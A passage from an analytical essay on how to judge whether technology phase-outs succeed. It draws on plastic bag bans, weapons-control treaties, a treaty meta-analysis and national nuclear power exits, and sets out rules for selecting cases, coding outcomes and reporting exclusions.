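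China's 2008 ban prohibited non-biodegradable plastic bags thinner than 25 microns and made shops charge for thicker ones. Supermarkets cut their use of plastic bags by 60 to 80 per cent, but officials enforced the rules poorly in food markets and small shops. The national effect depends on how many bags each kind of shop handed out before the ban. If supermarkets had handed out half of them and other sellers changed nothing, a 70 per cent cut in supermarkets would mean a 35 per cent cut overall. UNEP gives no such breakdown, so the national figure could be well above or below 35 per cent.

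Substitution can also defeat a ban that shops obey. Where the law prohibits only thin bags, shops can hand out thicker ones, which contain more plastic. UNEP reports that this has made the environmental problem worse in some places. Under Cameroon's 2014 ban, cheap alternatives were lacking, and people apparently smuggled bags in from neighbouring countries.

### Reversals

China also offers an early example of a repealed ban. It banned foam tableware in 1999, left the ban unenforced for most of the next fourteen years, and formally lifted it in 2013.

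New York City banned foam in 2015 but soon lifted the ban after protests from the plastics industry. It restored the ban in 2017, once it could show that the industry's claims were unfounded.

The United States federal government reversed its policy on drinking straws in February 2025. An executive order published in the Federal Register, *Ending Procurement and Forced Use of Paper Straws* (2025), directed federal agencies to stop buying paper straws and to drop policies against plastic ones that they had adopted under a December 2021 sustainability order, which the president had already revoked. It also called for a national strategy within 45 days that would cover, among other things, contracts with states that ban or penalise plastic straws.

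The order's repeal applies to federal purchasing and other federal policies, so news that America had "brought back plastic straws" would overstate it. The order puts pressure on states through federal contracts, but state and city bans on plastic straws stay in force until the state or city changes them, or a court or another law overrides them.

Some US states prevent towns from attempting bans. In 2017 Michigan prohibited its local authorities from restricting disposable plastics, and Idaho, Arizona and Missouri have similar laws. Because towns in those states were never allowed to pass a bag ban, they don't appear as failures in a list of attempts, and the record looks better than it would if opponents had had to defeat each ban separately.

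### Coding the attempts

The table codes thirteen attempts chosen to show the range of outcomes, so the proportions in it are not an estimate of how often bans succeed. The outcomes for plastic bags come from UNEP's review and may have changed since 2018.

| Attempt | Code | Why another coder might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bhutan, tobacco sales, 2004 | Repealed | Personal imports stayed legal, so the law may not have aimed to end use |
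| New Zealand, generational tobacco ban, 2022 | Repealed | It never took effect, so it may not count as tried |
| Maldives, generational tobacco ban, 2025 | Under way | Little room for disagreement yet |
| Britain, generational tobacco ban, 2026 | Under way | Sales restrictions begin only in 2027 |
| Guanaja, plastic bags, 2016 | Completed | The figure is early and the island is small |
| Rwanda, plastic bags, 2008 | Completed | A black market may have left some use |
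| Italy, non-biodegradable bags, 2011 | Partial | Plastic bag use fell by over 55 per cent, but some bags remained legal |
| China, thin plastic bags, 2008 | Partial | Weak enforcement outside supermarkets could make it stalled |
| South Africa, thin plastic bags, 2003 | Stalled | The levy on thicker bags kept some effect, which could make it partial |
| Bangladesh, polyethylene bags, 2002 | Stalled | The first years looked like success |
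| Bhutan, plastic bags, 1999 | Stalled | The government issued the ban again in 2005 and 2009, which could make three attempts |
| China, foam tableware, 1999 | Repealed | Without enforcement, it had stalled long before |
| United States, federal policies against plastic straws, 2021 | Repealed | The policies may have been preferences in purchasing, with no aim of ending use |

New Zealand's generational tobacco ban, which was repealed before it took effect, is the hardest case to include or exclude by preference alone. A study of whether generational bans reduce smoking can reasonably exclude it, but a study of whether governments carry out their decisions has to include it, because repeal before the start date is one of the most obvious ways for a decision to fail. Excluding every law that never took effect would remove failures from the sample without removing any successes.

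Bhutan's bag bans raise a different difficulty. Counting them as three attempts gives one country's persistent problem three times the weight, but counting them as one hides the government's repeated attempts. Tanzania presents the same choice because it approved a ban on plastic bags and bottles in 2006, never implemented it, and issued another in 2016.

Whether a ban counts as complete also depends on the scope it is measured against. China's bag ban applied only to thin bags. A coder who judged it by its own wording and looked only at supermarkets might call it close to complete, but it achieved much less against plastic bags in general. Coding each law by its own wording is more consistent, but it favours governments that promise little, because a ban on one thickness of bag is easier to complete than a ban on all bags.

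Including levies would change the table more than any of these choices. Ireland's levy would count as completed if a 90 per cent cut is sharp enough, and Denmark's, which roughly halved the number of bags, might count as partial. A coder could defend including or excluding levies, but only if she decided before seeing which ones had worked.

Even the order on straws could appear twice. Besides ending federal policies against plastic straws, it declares that the United States will "end the use of paper straws". Because paper straws are in wide use and the order is official and dated, a coder applying the definition literally would also have to enter it as an ongoing attempt to phase out paper straws.

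## Collections that record failures as well as successes

Two works published in 2022 list failures alongside successes, one for restrictions on weapons and the other for international treaties. About 60 per cent of the weapons restrictions with a known result succeeded or largely succeeded. The treaties outside trade and finance had no measurable effect on average. Neither work gives a success rate for phase-outs.

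### Forty-four attempts to restrict weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews earlier attempts to control weapons to judge whether states could agree to limit military uses of AI. Its table runs from rules on poisoned arrows in ancient Indian law to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The paper counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used. This is a looser test than completing a phase-out, because a treaty can pass it even if some states break the rules.

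The table has 44 rows and describes each result in words, so grouping them takes some judgement.

| Result | Rows | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | 32% | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Largely successful, or successful with exceptions | 11 | 25% | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | 9% | Incendiary weapons, 1980 |
| Short-lived or later collapsed | 6 | 14% | Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
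| Failed | 6 | 14% | Crossbows, 1097 and 1139 |
| Unknown | 3 | 7% | Poisoned arrows, ancient India |

Excluding the three unknown results, the success rate is 34 per cent if only outright successes count and 61 per cent if qualified successes count too.

Some of the labels are debatable. The table rates the cluster munitions treaty as generally successful, but an appendix to the same paper describes it as less successful than the land mine treaty and notes that Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have continued to use the weapons. Some ratings also depend on how long a restriction must last to count as a success. Henry VIII's limits on gun ownership lasted twenty years and count as short-lived. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles each lasted about thirty years before they collapsed. If lasting more than twenty years were enough, both treaties would be successes, and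 the success rate would rise to 66 per cent. The table also rates the series of agreements limiting American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arsenals as a success, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

Of the 16 attempts from before 1945 with known results, seven succeeded (44 per cent), compared with 18 of the 25 since then (72 per cent). States may have become better at writing agreements, but the earlier agreements were also tested by two world wars, while many of the later ones have only had to hold in peacetime.

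### How cases entered the table

The table comes from Scharre's earlier work and has no stated rule for choosing cases. Three of its rows involve no explicit agreement: Germany's withdrawal of sawback bayonets in the First World War, and American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. All three are successes, which is unsurprising because an unspoken understanding that fails leaves no document, and nobody knows to list it. Without these rows, the success rate drops from 61 to 58 per cent.

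Failed negotiations are mostly missing too. The table includes a proposed submarine ban that states never ratified, but it omits the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932 and ended without a treaty, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Nobody has counted such cases, but adding them would lower the rate.

Records are sparse for the oldest cases. All three cases with unknown results come from the ancient Indian texts, which show that somebody wrote a rule but not whether armies obeyed it. Rules that survive in no text can't appear in the collection.

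The rows also don't correspond one-to-one with treaties. Five agreements on nuclear arsenals share one row and count as one success. The Outer Space Treaty counts as two successes because it has one row for weapons of mass destruction in space and another for weapons on the Moon. Four regional treaties that created nuclear-free zones appear in two rows, both counted as successes. Counting by treaty instead of by row would give a different success rate.

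### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by two criteria, desirability and feasibility, building on earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes needless injury, harm to civilians and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can check on each other, and how many have to agree. Arms control has the best chance when both are high.

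They illustrate desirability with nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but so effective that the states that have them won't give them up. Gas is useful too, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, but most states have decided this is not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. They give great weight to fear of retaliation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could respond in kind.

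The table does not rate any weapon for desirability or feasibility, so it cannot test the two criteria directly. It does record the type of regulation, which gives a rough measure of clarity because a complete ban is usually easier to understand than a limit on numbers or a rule about when a weapon is allowed.

| Type of regulation | Known results | Successes, including qualified ones |
|---|---|---|
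| Ban | 27 | 20 (74%) |
| Limit, restriction or rule on use | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Unspoken restraint | 3 | 3 (100%) |

This fits the claim that clear rules work better, and the gap is large for so small a sample, but clarity may not be the cause. States may agree to a complete ban only on weapons they don't much want, and settle for limits on the ones they do. At least five of the 14 outright successes concern weapons or locations that no military was using much: blinding lasers, and weapons in Antarctica, in space, on the Moon and on the seabed. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions are also less simple than they look. Australia, for example, made sure the definition of a cluster munition excluded artillery shells it wanted to keep.

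In ten rows of the table with known results, the only motive is avoiding unnecessary suffering, mainly that of soldiers, and eight of those rows are successes. In eight rows the only motive is reducing civilian casualties, and just two are successes, the 1997 land mine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty. Harm to civilians is part of horribleness, so the difference has to come from military value or feasibility. Scharre and Lamberth can explain this, because bombers and submarines proved extremely useful in war and commanders found the rules on them almost impossible to follow. But they are explaining it after the event, when a weapon that states refused to give up will look valuable for that reason. The military value criterion could therefore fit nearly any outcome unless somebody rated the weapon's value beforehand. The table is consistent with the two criteria but is not an independent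 test of them, since Scharre and Lamberth developed them with the same history in view.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected other researchers' measurements of treaties' effects for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. They then combined the results of the 82 stronger studies statistically in a meta-analysis covering 53 treaties. A protocol published in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by policy area and by enforcement, so the team did not pick these after seeing which ones gave striking results.

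The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, torture and pollution. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose a study finds that a treaty cut a pollutant by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. The z-statistic is 4, which is strong evidence of an effect. If the standard error were 8 points, the z-statistic would be 1, and the study could not rule out that the treaty did nothing, although its best estimate would still be a cut of 8 points. "No measurable effect" can therefore mean that a treaty failed or that the data were too poor to tell. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, allows for both possibilities.

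The next table combines their results with the counts of enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four areas |

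These results do not give a success rate for treaties. The combined result for a policy area can be close to zero because none of its treaties worked, or because some worked and others did harm. One study of the UN Convention against Torture found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that they were more likely to.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. The evidence is thin for such strong advice, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms. Both were environmental, so the finding seems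 to rest on two treaties and could reflect other ways in which they differed from the rest.

The result on transparency can be reconciled with Scharre and Lamberth's view that states must be able to check on each other. A treaty may require reports that nobody reads, while satellites can reveal a rival's missile silos without any treaty provision. The works agree more closely on how the number of states matters. Scharre and Lamberth expect control to be easier when fewer states are needed, and Poirier and Hoffman report signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums have smaller effects, perhaps because wide consensus requires weaker terms.

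No formal reply to Hoffman and colleagues seems to have appeared, but researchers had already debated the kind of evidence they used. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that improvements after countries ratify human rights treaties may only continue long-term trends, which would make the treaties look more effective than they are. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses* describes how the data may instead hide a real improvement, because monitors now detect more torture and apply the word to more practices. Governments also choose which treaties to sign. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them, which could help explain why the Convention on the Rights of the Child is associated with more child labour.

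### The Montreal Protocol and the treaties nobody evaluated

The near-elimination of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol does not conflict with these findings, because an average over five environmental treaties is weak evidence about any one of them and even weaker evidence about a treaty outside the group. Down To Earth singles out the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides as less successful.

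The Montreal Protocol's effect is also hard to estimate for a meta-analysis. Researchers often compare a treaty's members with non-members, but almost every country has joined the Protocol. They would instead have to estimate how many CFCs the world would have produced without it, and cheaper substitutes or national bans might have reduced production anyway. The Protocol restricts trade with non-members, which fits the finding on enforcement. But CFCs also had few producers, so researchers can't tell from the Protocol's success which feature mattered.

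A news article on environmental treaties, *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*, reasonably calls the Protocol a notable exception, but it also describes the work of Hoffman and colleagues as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. That is roughly the number of treaties in existence. The meta-analysis covers 53, or about 0.02 per cent of them. *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts more than 400 multilateral environmental agreements, so the five in the meta-analysis are about 1 per cent of those.

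Those 53 treaties are not a random sample. Scholars study treaties for which data exist, and countries have recorded trade far longer and more carefully than most environmental damage. Journals may also prefer studies that find an effect, which would make treaties in general look more effective than they are. If so, the poor results outside trade and finance are more worrying. On the other hand, a treaty that quietly solved its problem may never be evaluated.

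Collections of treaty evaluations omit negotiations that end without a treaty, because these produce nothing whose effect researchers could measure. The talks on plastics could still end that way. University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) argues that plastic-producing states are either forcing a deadlock or pushing for vague commitments with little enforcement. A permanent deadlock would never appear in these collections, while a weak treaty might appear years later as one with no measurable effect.

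### Rates with the failures included

Collections that include failures have lower and less certain success rates than a success-only list, where the rate is always 100 per cent. The table also includes UNEP's review of plastic bag measures and Maas's count of nuclear weapons programmes, both from earlier sections.

| Collection | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons restrictions | States held back, at least largely | 61%, or 34% for outright successes only |
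| Plastic bag bans and levies | Pollution or bag use fell dramatically within a year | Between 30% and 80% |
| Nuclear weapons programmes | The state has no arsenal today | 71% to 76% |
| Treaties outside trade and finance | Studies detect the intended effect | No rate, but no measurable effect on average |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the cases and the standards differ. Still, someone who has heard only about CFCs and leaded petrol should be less optimistic after seeing them. A person could list 14 outright successes from Scharre and Lamberth's table, more than most people offer, without mentioning the 27 other cases with known results. The figures also don't show that attempts to restrain a technology nearly always fail. The table leaves out the fuel declines studied by Vinichenko and colleagues, which give no success rate.

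### Weapons, treaties and everyday technologies

Most people never use land mines or nerve agents, so a ban on these weapons requires little change from them. A government can order its own forces to comply, and outside wartime it may not be using the weapons anyway. A phase-out of petrol cars or cigarettes has to change what millions of people do every day, so they have far more chances to break the rule and more reason to vote against it.

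When two rivals both give up a weapon such as gas, each also becomes safer from the other, and each can threaten to resume using it if the other cheats. Households that give up a consumer product, such as plastic bags, usually gain no such protection when their neighbours do the same. Firms that compete by adopting new technology are more like rival armies, since each might accept a limit that bound all the others.

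A technology can be restricted in war but remain in use in civilian life. Most armies have stopped using expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, but police forces and private gun owners use them regularly. Riot control agents are illegal to use against enemy soldiers, though they can legally be used against rioting civilians. Scharre and Lamberth record the ban on expanding bullets as a success in limiting battlefield use, but a researcher studying whether the bullet itself was phased out would have to call the phase-out partial.

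Treaties are also an awkward comparison because most of the phase-outs described in earlier sections are national or local laws, which a government can enforce with its own inspectors and courts. Trade treaties, the group with the best results, mostly remove barriers to things businesses already want to do, so their success is weak evidence that governments can make businesses and households give up a technology.

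## How to draw up a fair list of attempts, with nuclear power as the example

Scharre and Lamberth include failures in their table of weapons restrictions, but they give no rule for choosing cases, so readers can't check which cases are missing. A fair list needs rules that the researcher writes down before looking at outcomes. The eight steps below set such rules and apply them to national decisions to phase out nuclear power. These decisions are a convenient example because governments usually make them in public, and it is easy to check whether a reactor still supplies electricity.

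### Why outcomes must not choose the cases

The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers. They concluded that such control helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher.

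A researcher can make the same mistake without looking at outcomes. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But income per head grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in East Asia, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing countries by region was close to choosing them by growth. Geddes recommends identifying every case to which a claim should apply and, if there are too many to study, taking a random sample. She still sees hand-picked cases as useful for suggesting explanations, though not for testing them.

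Adding failures to a list does not settle what caused the successes. Theda Skocpol, a sociologist, argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol thought necessary. She found eight defeats in war that involved invasion or lost territory, and only one of them led to a revolution within twenty years. Sekhon, another political scientist, replies that this is compelling only if a threat has to be a necessary or sufficient cause of revolution. A threat might instead make revolution more likely.

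After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany confirmed its nuclear exit and completed it, Japan adopted a phase-out goal and later dropped it, and Switzerland began a phase-out that is still unfinished. These mixed results alone can't show whether accidents make a difference, because a researcher would have to compare them with attempts that no accident had prompted.

Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, address a different danger, that of filling a study with irrelevant non-events. They advise researchers to include a negative case, one where the outcome did not happen, only if the outcome was possible there. Denmark has never had a nuclear power station to close, so its lack of closures is not evidence about phase-outs.

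The relevant cases depend on the question. About 36 countries, counting Taiwan, have run power reactors, and 11 of them made decisions that qualify as attempts under the rules below. The other 25 matter to a study of why governments attempt phase-outs, because they could have tried. They don't belong in a success rate, because they made no qualifying decision to carry out. Four of the 11 attempts (36 per cent) were completed. Counting the other 25 countries as failures would reduce that rate to 11 per cent.

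### 1. Fix a threshold for entrenchment

A minimum share of electricity supply separates countries that relied on nuclear power from those where it was marginal. Nuclear power provided less than 5 per cent of Italy's electricity in 1986 and about 5 per cent of the Netherlands' in 1994, so a threshold of 10 per cent would exclude Italy's completed attempt to give it up and the Netherlands' repealed one.

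The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary. *Appendix F*, a methodological note to a study of government intervention, criticises Mahoney and Goertz's principle because, when a variable runs along a scale, the researcher has to choose the point at which the outcome becomes possible, and critics can always dispute that choice. *Appendix F* tries both the median and the average as cutoffs and finds that neither excludes more than a handful of cases. Trying several thresholds is good practice. Raising the one for nuclear power to 20 per cent would also exclude Taiwan and leave Spain on the borderline.

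The date at which nuclear power's share of electricity is measured matters more than the exact threshold. The right figure is the share when the government made its decision. Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Taiwan now generate no nuclear electricity, so a threshold applied to current shares would exclude every completed phase-out.

Even that rule gives an odd result for Japan. Nuclear power supplied roughly 30 per cent of the country's electricity before Fukushima but only about 2 per cent in 2012, when the government announced its goal, because nearly all the reactors were idle. Power companies still owned the reactors and nearby towns still depended on them for jobs, so the share before the accident is the better measure.

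### 2. Define an attempt by a dated official act

*From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) counts taxes and the removal of subsidies among the means of phasing something out, and also discusses voluntary efforts by car makers. That breadth suits a discussion of policy, but two researchers who counted attempts this way would get very different totals. Researchers can agree more easily on dated official acts, so the list below includes only laws, treaties, votes of parliament, referendums that a government acted on, and plans that a government announced as its policy.

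Sweden is a straightforward case. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament decided to end nuclear power by 2010. Italy is less straightforward because its 1987 referendum questions concerned matters such as the siting of plants and payments to host towns. Voters did not directly order any closures, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed the plants by 1990. A researcher who relied on later summaries would probably never learn what the referendum questions were.

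In a 2017 referendum, Swiss voters approved a law that bans new nuclear plants but sets no end date for existing ones, which can run for as long as they are safe (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). The law would end nuclear power eventually, so it counts here as an attempt, though a stricter definition would leave it out.

Japan is the weakest entry. In September 2012 a government council adopted the goal of using no nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the cabinet agreed only to take the goal into account.

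A proposal counts as an attempt only if it became a decision. Swiss voters rejected a nuclear phase-out in 2003 by 66 per cent to 34. That was not a failed phase-out, because there was no decision to carry out.

### 3. Choose the unit of analysis

Each case here is one continuous attempt by one country. No worldwide body has set an end date for nuclear power, so there is no global attempt to count. As with coal, the national results provide little evidence about global use.

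If the list counted reactors, Belgium would contribute five closures and two reactors that stayed open instead of one repealed attempt. Germany had 19 reactors when it decided to leave nuclear power and Lithuania had two, so Germany would count almost ten times as much. Counting reactors makes sense for a study of how much capacity closed, but not for one of how often governments carry out their decisions.

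Rinscheid and colleagues prefer to study whole systems rather than single technologies. They point out that Britain removed coal from electricity generation while much of its energy system continued to support natural gas. Studying whole systems is a good way to judge whether a phase-out solved the underlying problem, but it is harder to use in a count because nobody can date the end of a system.

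Countries can also change their policy during a phase-out. The German government announced its nuclear exit in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2002. In 2010 a later government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. After Fukushima, the same government reversed the extension and set the end of 2022 as the final date for the exit.

Germany's exit could be counted as one attempt or two. Under the list's rule, a new attempt begins only if a later authority cancelled the earlier one. Germany delayed its exit in 2010 but did not give it up, so the list includes it as one attempt. Counting two would make the 2000 attempt a failure and the 2011 attempt a success, and would lower the overall success rate from 4 in 11 to 4 in 12.

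### 4. Find attempts in sources from the time

Lists compiled today can leave out successes as well as failures. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, mainly covers countries that have reactors or plan to build them. Its chapter on Europe has no entry for Italy or Lithuania, two of the four completed cases. The table of reactors at the end of 2025 in *Nuclear power around the world*, by the Spanish nuclear industry association Foro Nuclear, has no row for Taiwan, another of the four. Anyone who looked for past phase-outs in either source would underestimate how many governments had completed one.

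A better search would begin with all 36 countries that have ever run power reactors. For each one, the researcher would search statutes, referendum results, government programmes and coalition agreements since the 1970s for local terms such as the German *Atomausstieg* (nuclear exit). Documents from the time record what a government promised before anyone knew whether it would keep the promise.

Coalition agreements are especially useful because they record promises that never became law. In Belgium, the parties entering government in 1999 agreed to phase out nuclear power, and parliament passed the phase-out law in 2003. If the coalition had collapsed in 2001, the attempt would not appear in the statute book.

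The 11 attempts listed below come mostly from recent accounts, not from a search of this kind. The list probably omits some plans that governments announced and soon dropped, so the share of attempts counted as completed may be too high.

### 5. Set a closing date

A study's conclusion can depend on the year in which the study ends. Geddes cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who followed inflation in Chile up to 1961. Prices had risen by 33 per cent in 1959, but by only 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman argued that groups competing for a larger share of national income would eventually see that the contest was futile, and that inflation would come under control. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. The two years of lower inflation were an exception, which she attributes to the policies of a conservative president who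 had won with 31 per cent of the vote.

A study of nuclear phase-outs with a cutoff of December 2025 would have had a similar problem with Taiwan. According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025), Taiwan shut its last reactor on 17 May 2025, and GRS describes the phase-out as complete. But in March 2026, President Lai Ching-te announced plans to restart two of the three nuclear plants, and the state power company then applied to the regulator.

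Italy's reversal took much longer. On 23 September 2026 its Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares a return to nuclear power (Zampano, 2026, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*). The government has twelve months to write the rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, and construction of any new reactor is still years away.

The closing date here is 30 September 2026, the end of a quarter. Researchers should choose it in advance, and for convenience. If they wait for a pending vote because they expect it to help their argument, they are again choosing cases by outcome.

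### 6. Define outcomes and a time limit

The possible outcomes are the five used throughout: completed, partial, stalled, repealed and still under way. Agreeing on them early avoids disputes later. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that debates about selection bias sometimes get stuck on disagreements about the dependent variable, the outcome a study sets out to explain.

Several nuclear cases fit two categories at once, so the researcher needs rules for choosing between them.

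In Taiwan, a 2017 law required all reactors to stop by 2025. Voters repealed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government let the operating licences expire anyway, so the attempt was both repealed and completed. An attempt counts as completed here if use ended as planned.

Belgium closed reactors in the same year that its parliament repealed the law requiring their closure. Canary Media (2025) counted two closures by the start of December, and GRS gives three for the whole year. Five of Belgium's seven reactors have now closed, and the other two are to run until 2035. The phase-out is listed as repealed because Belgium no longer intends to finish it, although a coder could call it partial. GRS reports the repeal but still names Belgium among the countries planning to phase out nuclear power.

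The list counts Sweden's phase-out as repealed rather than as a partial success, even though the country had twelve reactors in 1999 and has six today. Only two of the six closed under the phase-out policy. The owners of the other four decided to close them in 2015, six years after the government had dropped the policy. Sweden had also brought six new reactors into service in the five years after the referendum. Rinscheid and colleagues cite Sweden as an example of a reversal.

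Without a time limit, a phase-out that never finished would never count as a failure. Each country could be held to its own deadline, but this can turn a trivial delay into a failure. Germany missed its final deadline by three and a half months because it kept three reactors running through the winter of 2022–23. Alternatively, every country could be given the same limit, such as 20 years, which is long enough to build replacement power stations and short enough to be useful to the people who took the decision. Italy took about three years from the decision to the last closure, Lithuania six, Taiwan nine and Germany 23, so of these four only Germany would miss a 20-year limit.

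The table applies these rules. The nuclear shares are approximate and refer to the time of the decision, except for Japan.

| Country | Decision | Nuclear share | End date | Outcome | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Parliament, 1980 | 25% | 2010 | Repealed, 2009–10 | Six reactors, more planned |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | Under 5% | None | Completed, 1990 | New law prepares a return |
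| Netherlands | Parliament, 1994 | 5% | 2003 | Repealed, 2005–06 | One reactor, two more planned |
| Germany | Government, 2000; law, 2002 | 30% | 2022 (set in 2011) | Completed, 2023 | No power reactors |
| Belgium | Law, 2003 | 55% | 2025 | Repealed, 2025 | Two reactors, until 2035 |
| Lithuania | EU accession treaty, 2003 | 80% | 2009 | Completed, 2009 | No power reactors |
| Switzerland | Government, 2011; law, 2017 | 40% | None | Under way | Four reactors, repeal awaits a vote |
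| Japan | Government strategy, 2012 | 30% before Fukushima | 2030s | Repealed, 2014 | Some reactors running, 19 suspended |
| Taiwan | Government, 2016; law, 2017 | 15% | 2025 | Completed, 2025 | Restart of two plants planned |
| South Korea | Government plan, 2017 | 30% | None | Repealed, 2022 | 26 reactors, three being built |
| Spain | Government plan, 2023 | 20% | 2035 | Under way | Seven reactors, delay requested |

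Lithuania gave up far more of its electricity supply than any other country in the table. It agreed to do so as a condition of joining the European Union, which objected to reactors of the Chernobyl design. Lithuania's case is the table's clearest evidence that a country can give up a technology it depends on heavily, though few governments face that kind of outside pressure or receive such a valuable reward.

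The two unfinished attempts could soon change category. Spain still plans to shut its reactors between 2027 and 2035, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. But GRS reports that in November 2025 three power companies applied to run both reactors at Almaraz, where the first closure is due, until June 2030.

The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, but voters will have the final say, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*. Bluewin's *The campaign for the referendum on ending the nuclear phase-out has begun* reports that opponents in parliament accused the majority of disregarding the earlier popular vote. In September the opponents secured a referendum on the repeal. The ban stands and the attempt remains under way until voters decide.

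### 7. Have two people code separately

A researcher who knows which answer would help his argument may lean towards it in close cases. Two people should therefore apply the written rules to the same documents independently and report how often they agreed.

Suppose that one coder records the outcomes in the table, and another calls Belgium partial and Switzerland repealed. They agree on nine of eleven cases, or 82 per cent. Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for it:

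kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each category. Both use "completed" four times and "repealed" five times. One uses "under way" for the other two cases, while the other coder uses "under way" once and "partial" once. Expected chance agreement is therefore (4 × 4 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 121, or 36 per cent. This gives a kappa of 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

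Kappa does not measure how much the disagreements affect the success rate. These two coders disagree about two countries, yet both count four completed attempts. If they had disagreed only about Taiwan, their kappa would have been higher, but one would have reported a success rate of 36 per cent and the other 27 per cent. With so few cases, the coders should list every disagreement and explain how they settled it.

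### 8. Publish the exclusions

Readers can't judge a list fairly unless they know what the researcher considered and left out. These are the main exclusions for nuclear power.

| Excluded case | What happened | Reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Voters rejected the opening of a finished plant | Restraint |
| Philippines, 1986 | The government shelved a finished plant | Restraint |
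| Spain, 1983 | The government stopped new plants | Existing reactors could continue |
| Italy, 2011 | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power | No reactors left to phase out |
| France, 2015 | A law aimed to cut the nuclear share to 50 per cent | Reduction, not an end to use |
| Armenia, 1989 | Its only plant closed after an earthquake and later restarted | The Soviet government made the decision |
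| Kazakhstan, 1999 | Its only power reactor closed | No known decision to phase out nuclear power |
| California | The state planned to close its last plant, then kept it open | Not a national decision |

Readers are most likely to dispute the exclusion of Austria. It had built a complete nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, when voters rejected its opening in November 1978 by a margin of about one percentage point. Parliament then banned nuclear power. Writing off a very expensive plant was a harder choice than deciding not to build one. But the plant had never supplied electricity to households, so Austria did not have to replace any existing supply.

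Under the definitions used here, that makes Austria a case of restraint. PBS lists it with Germany and Italy as a country that outlawed nuclear power. That is legally accurate, but it groups a country that never ran a nuclear power station with one that closed 19 reactors. Adding Austria and the Philippines to the list as completed phase-outs would raise the success rate from 36 to 46 per cent.

Including some of the excluded cases would lower the rate. The French law would count as a failure, because a later government postponed its 2025 target and parliament eventually abolished it. California's reversal would be another failure, but a researcher who included one American state would have to search every state and province with reactors.

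### How far the rules move the rate

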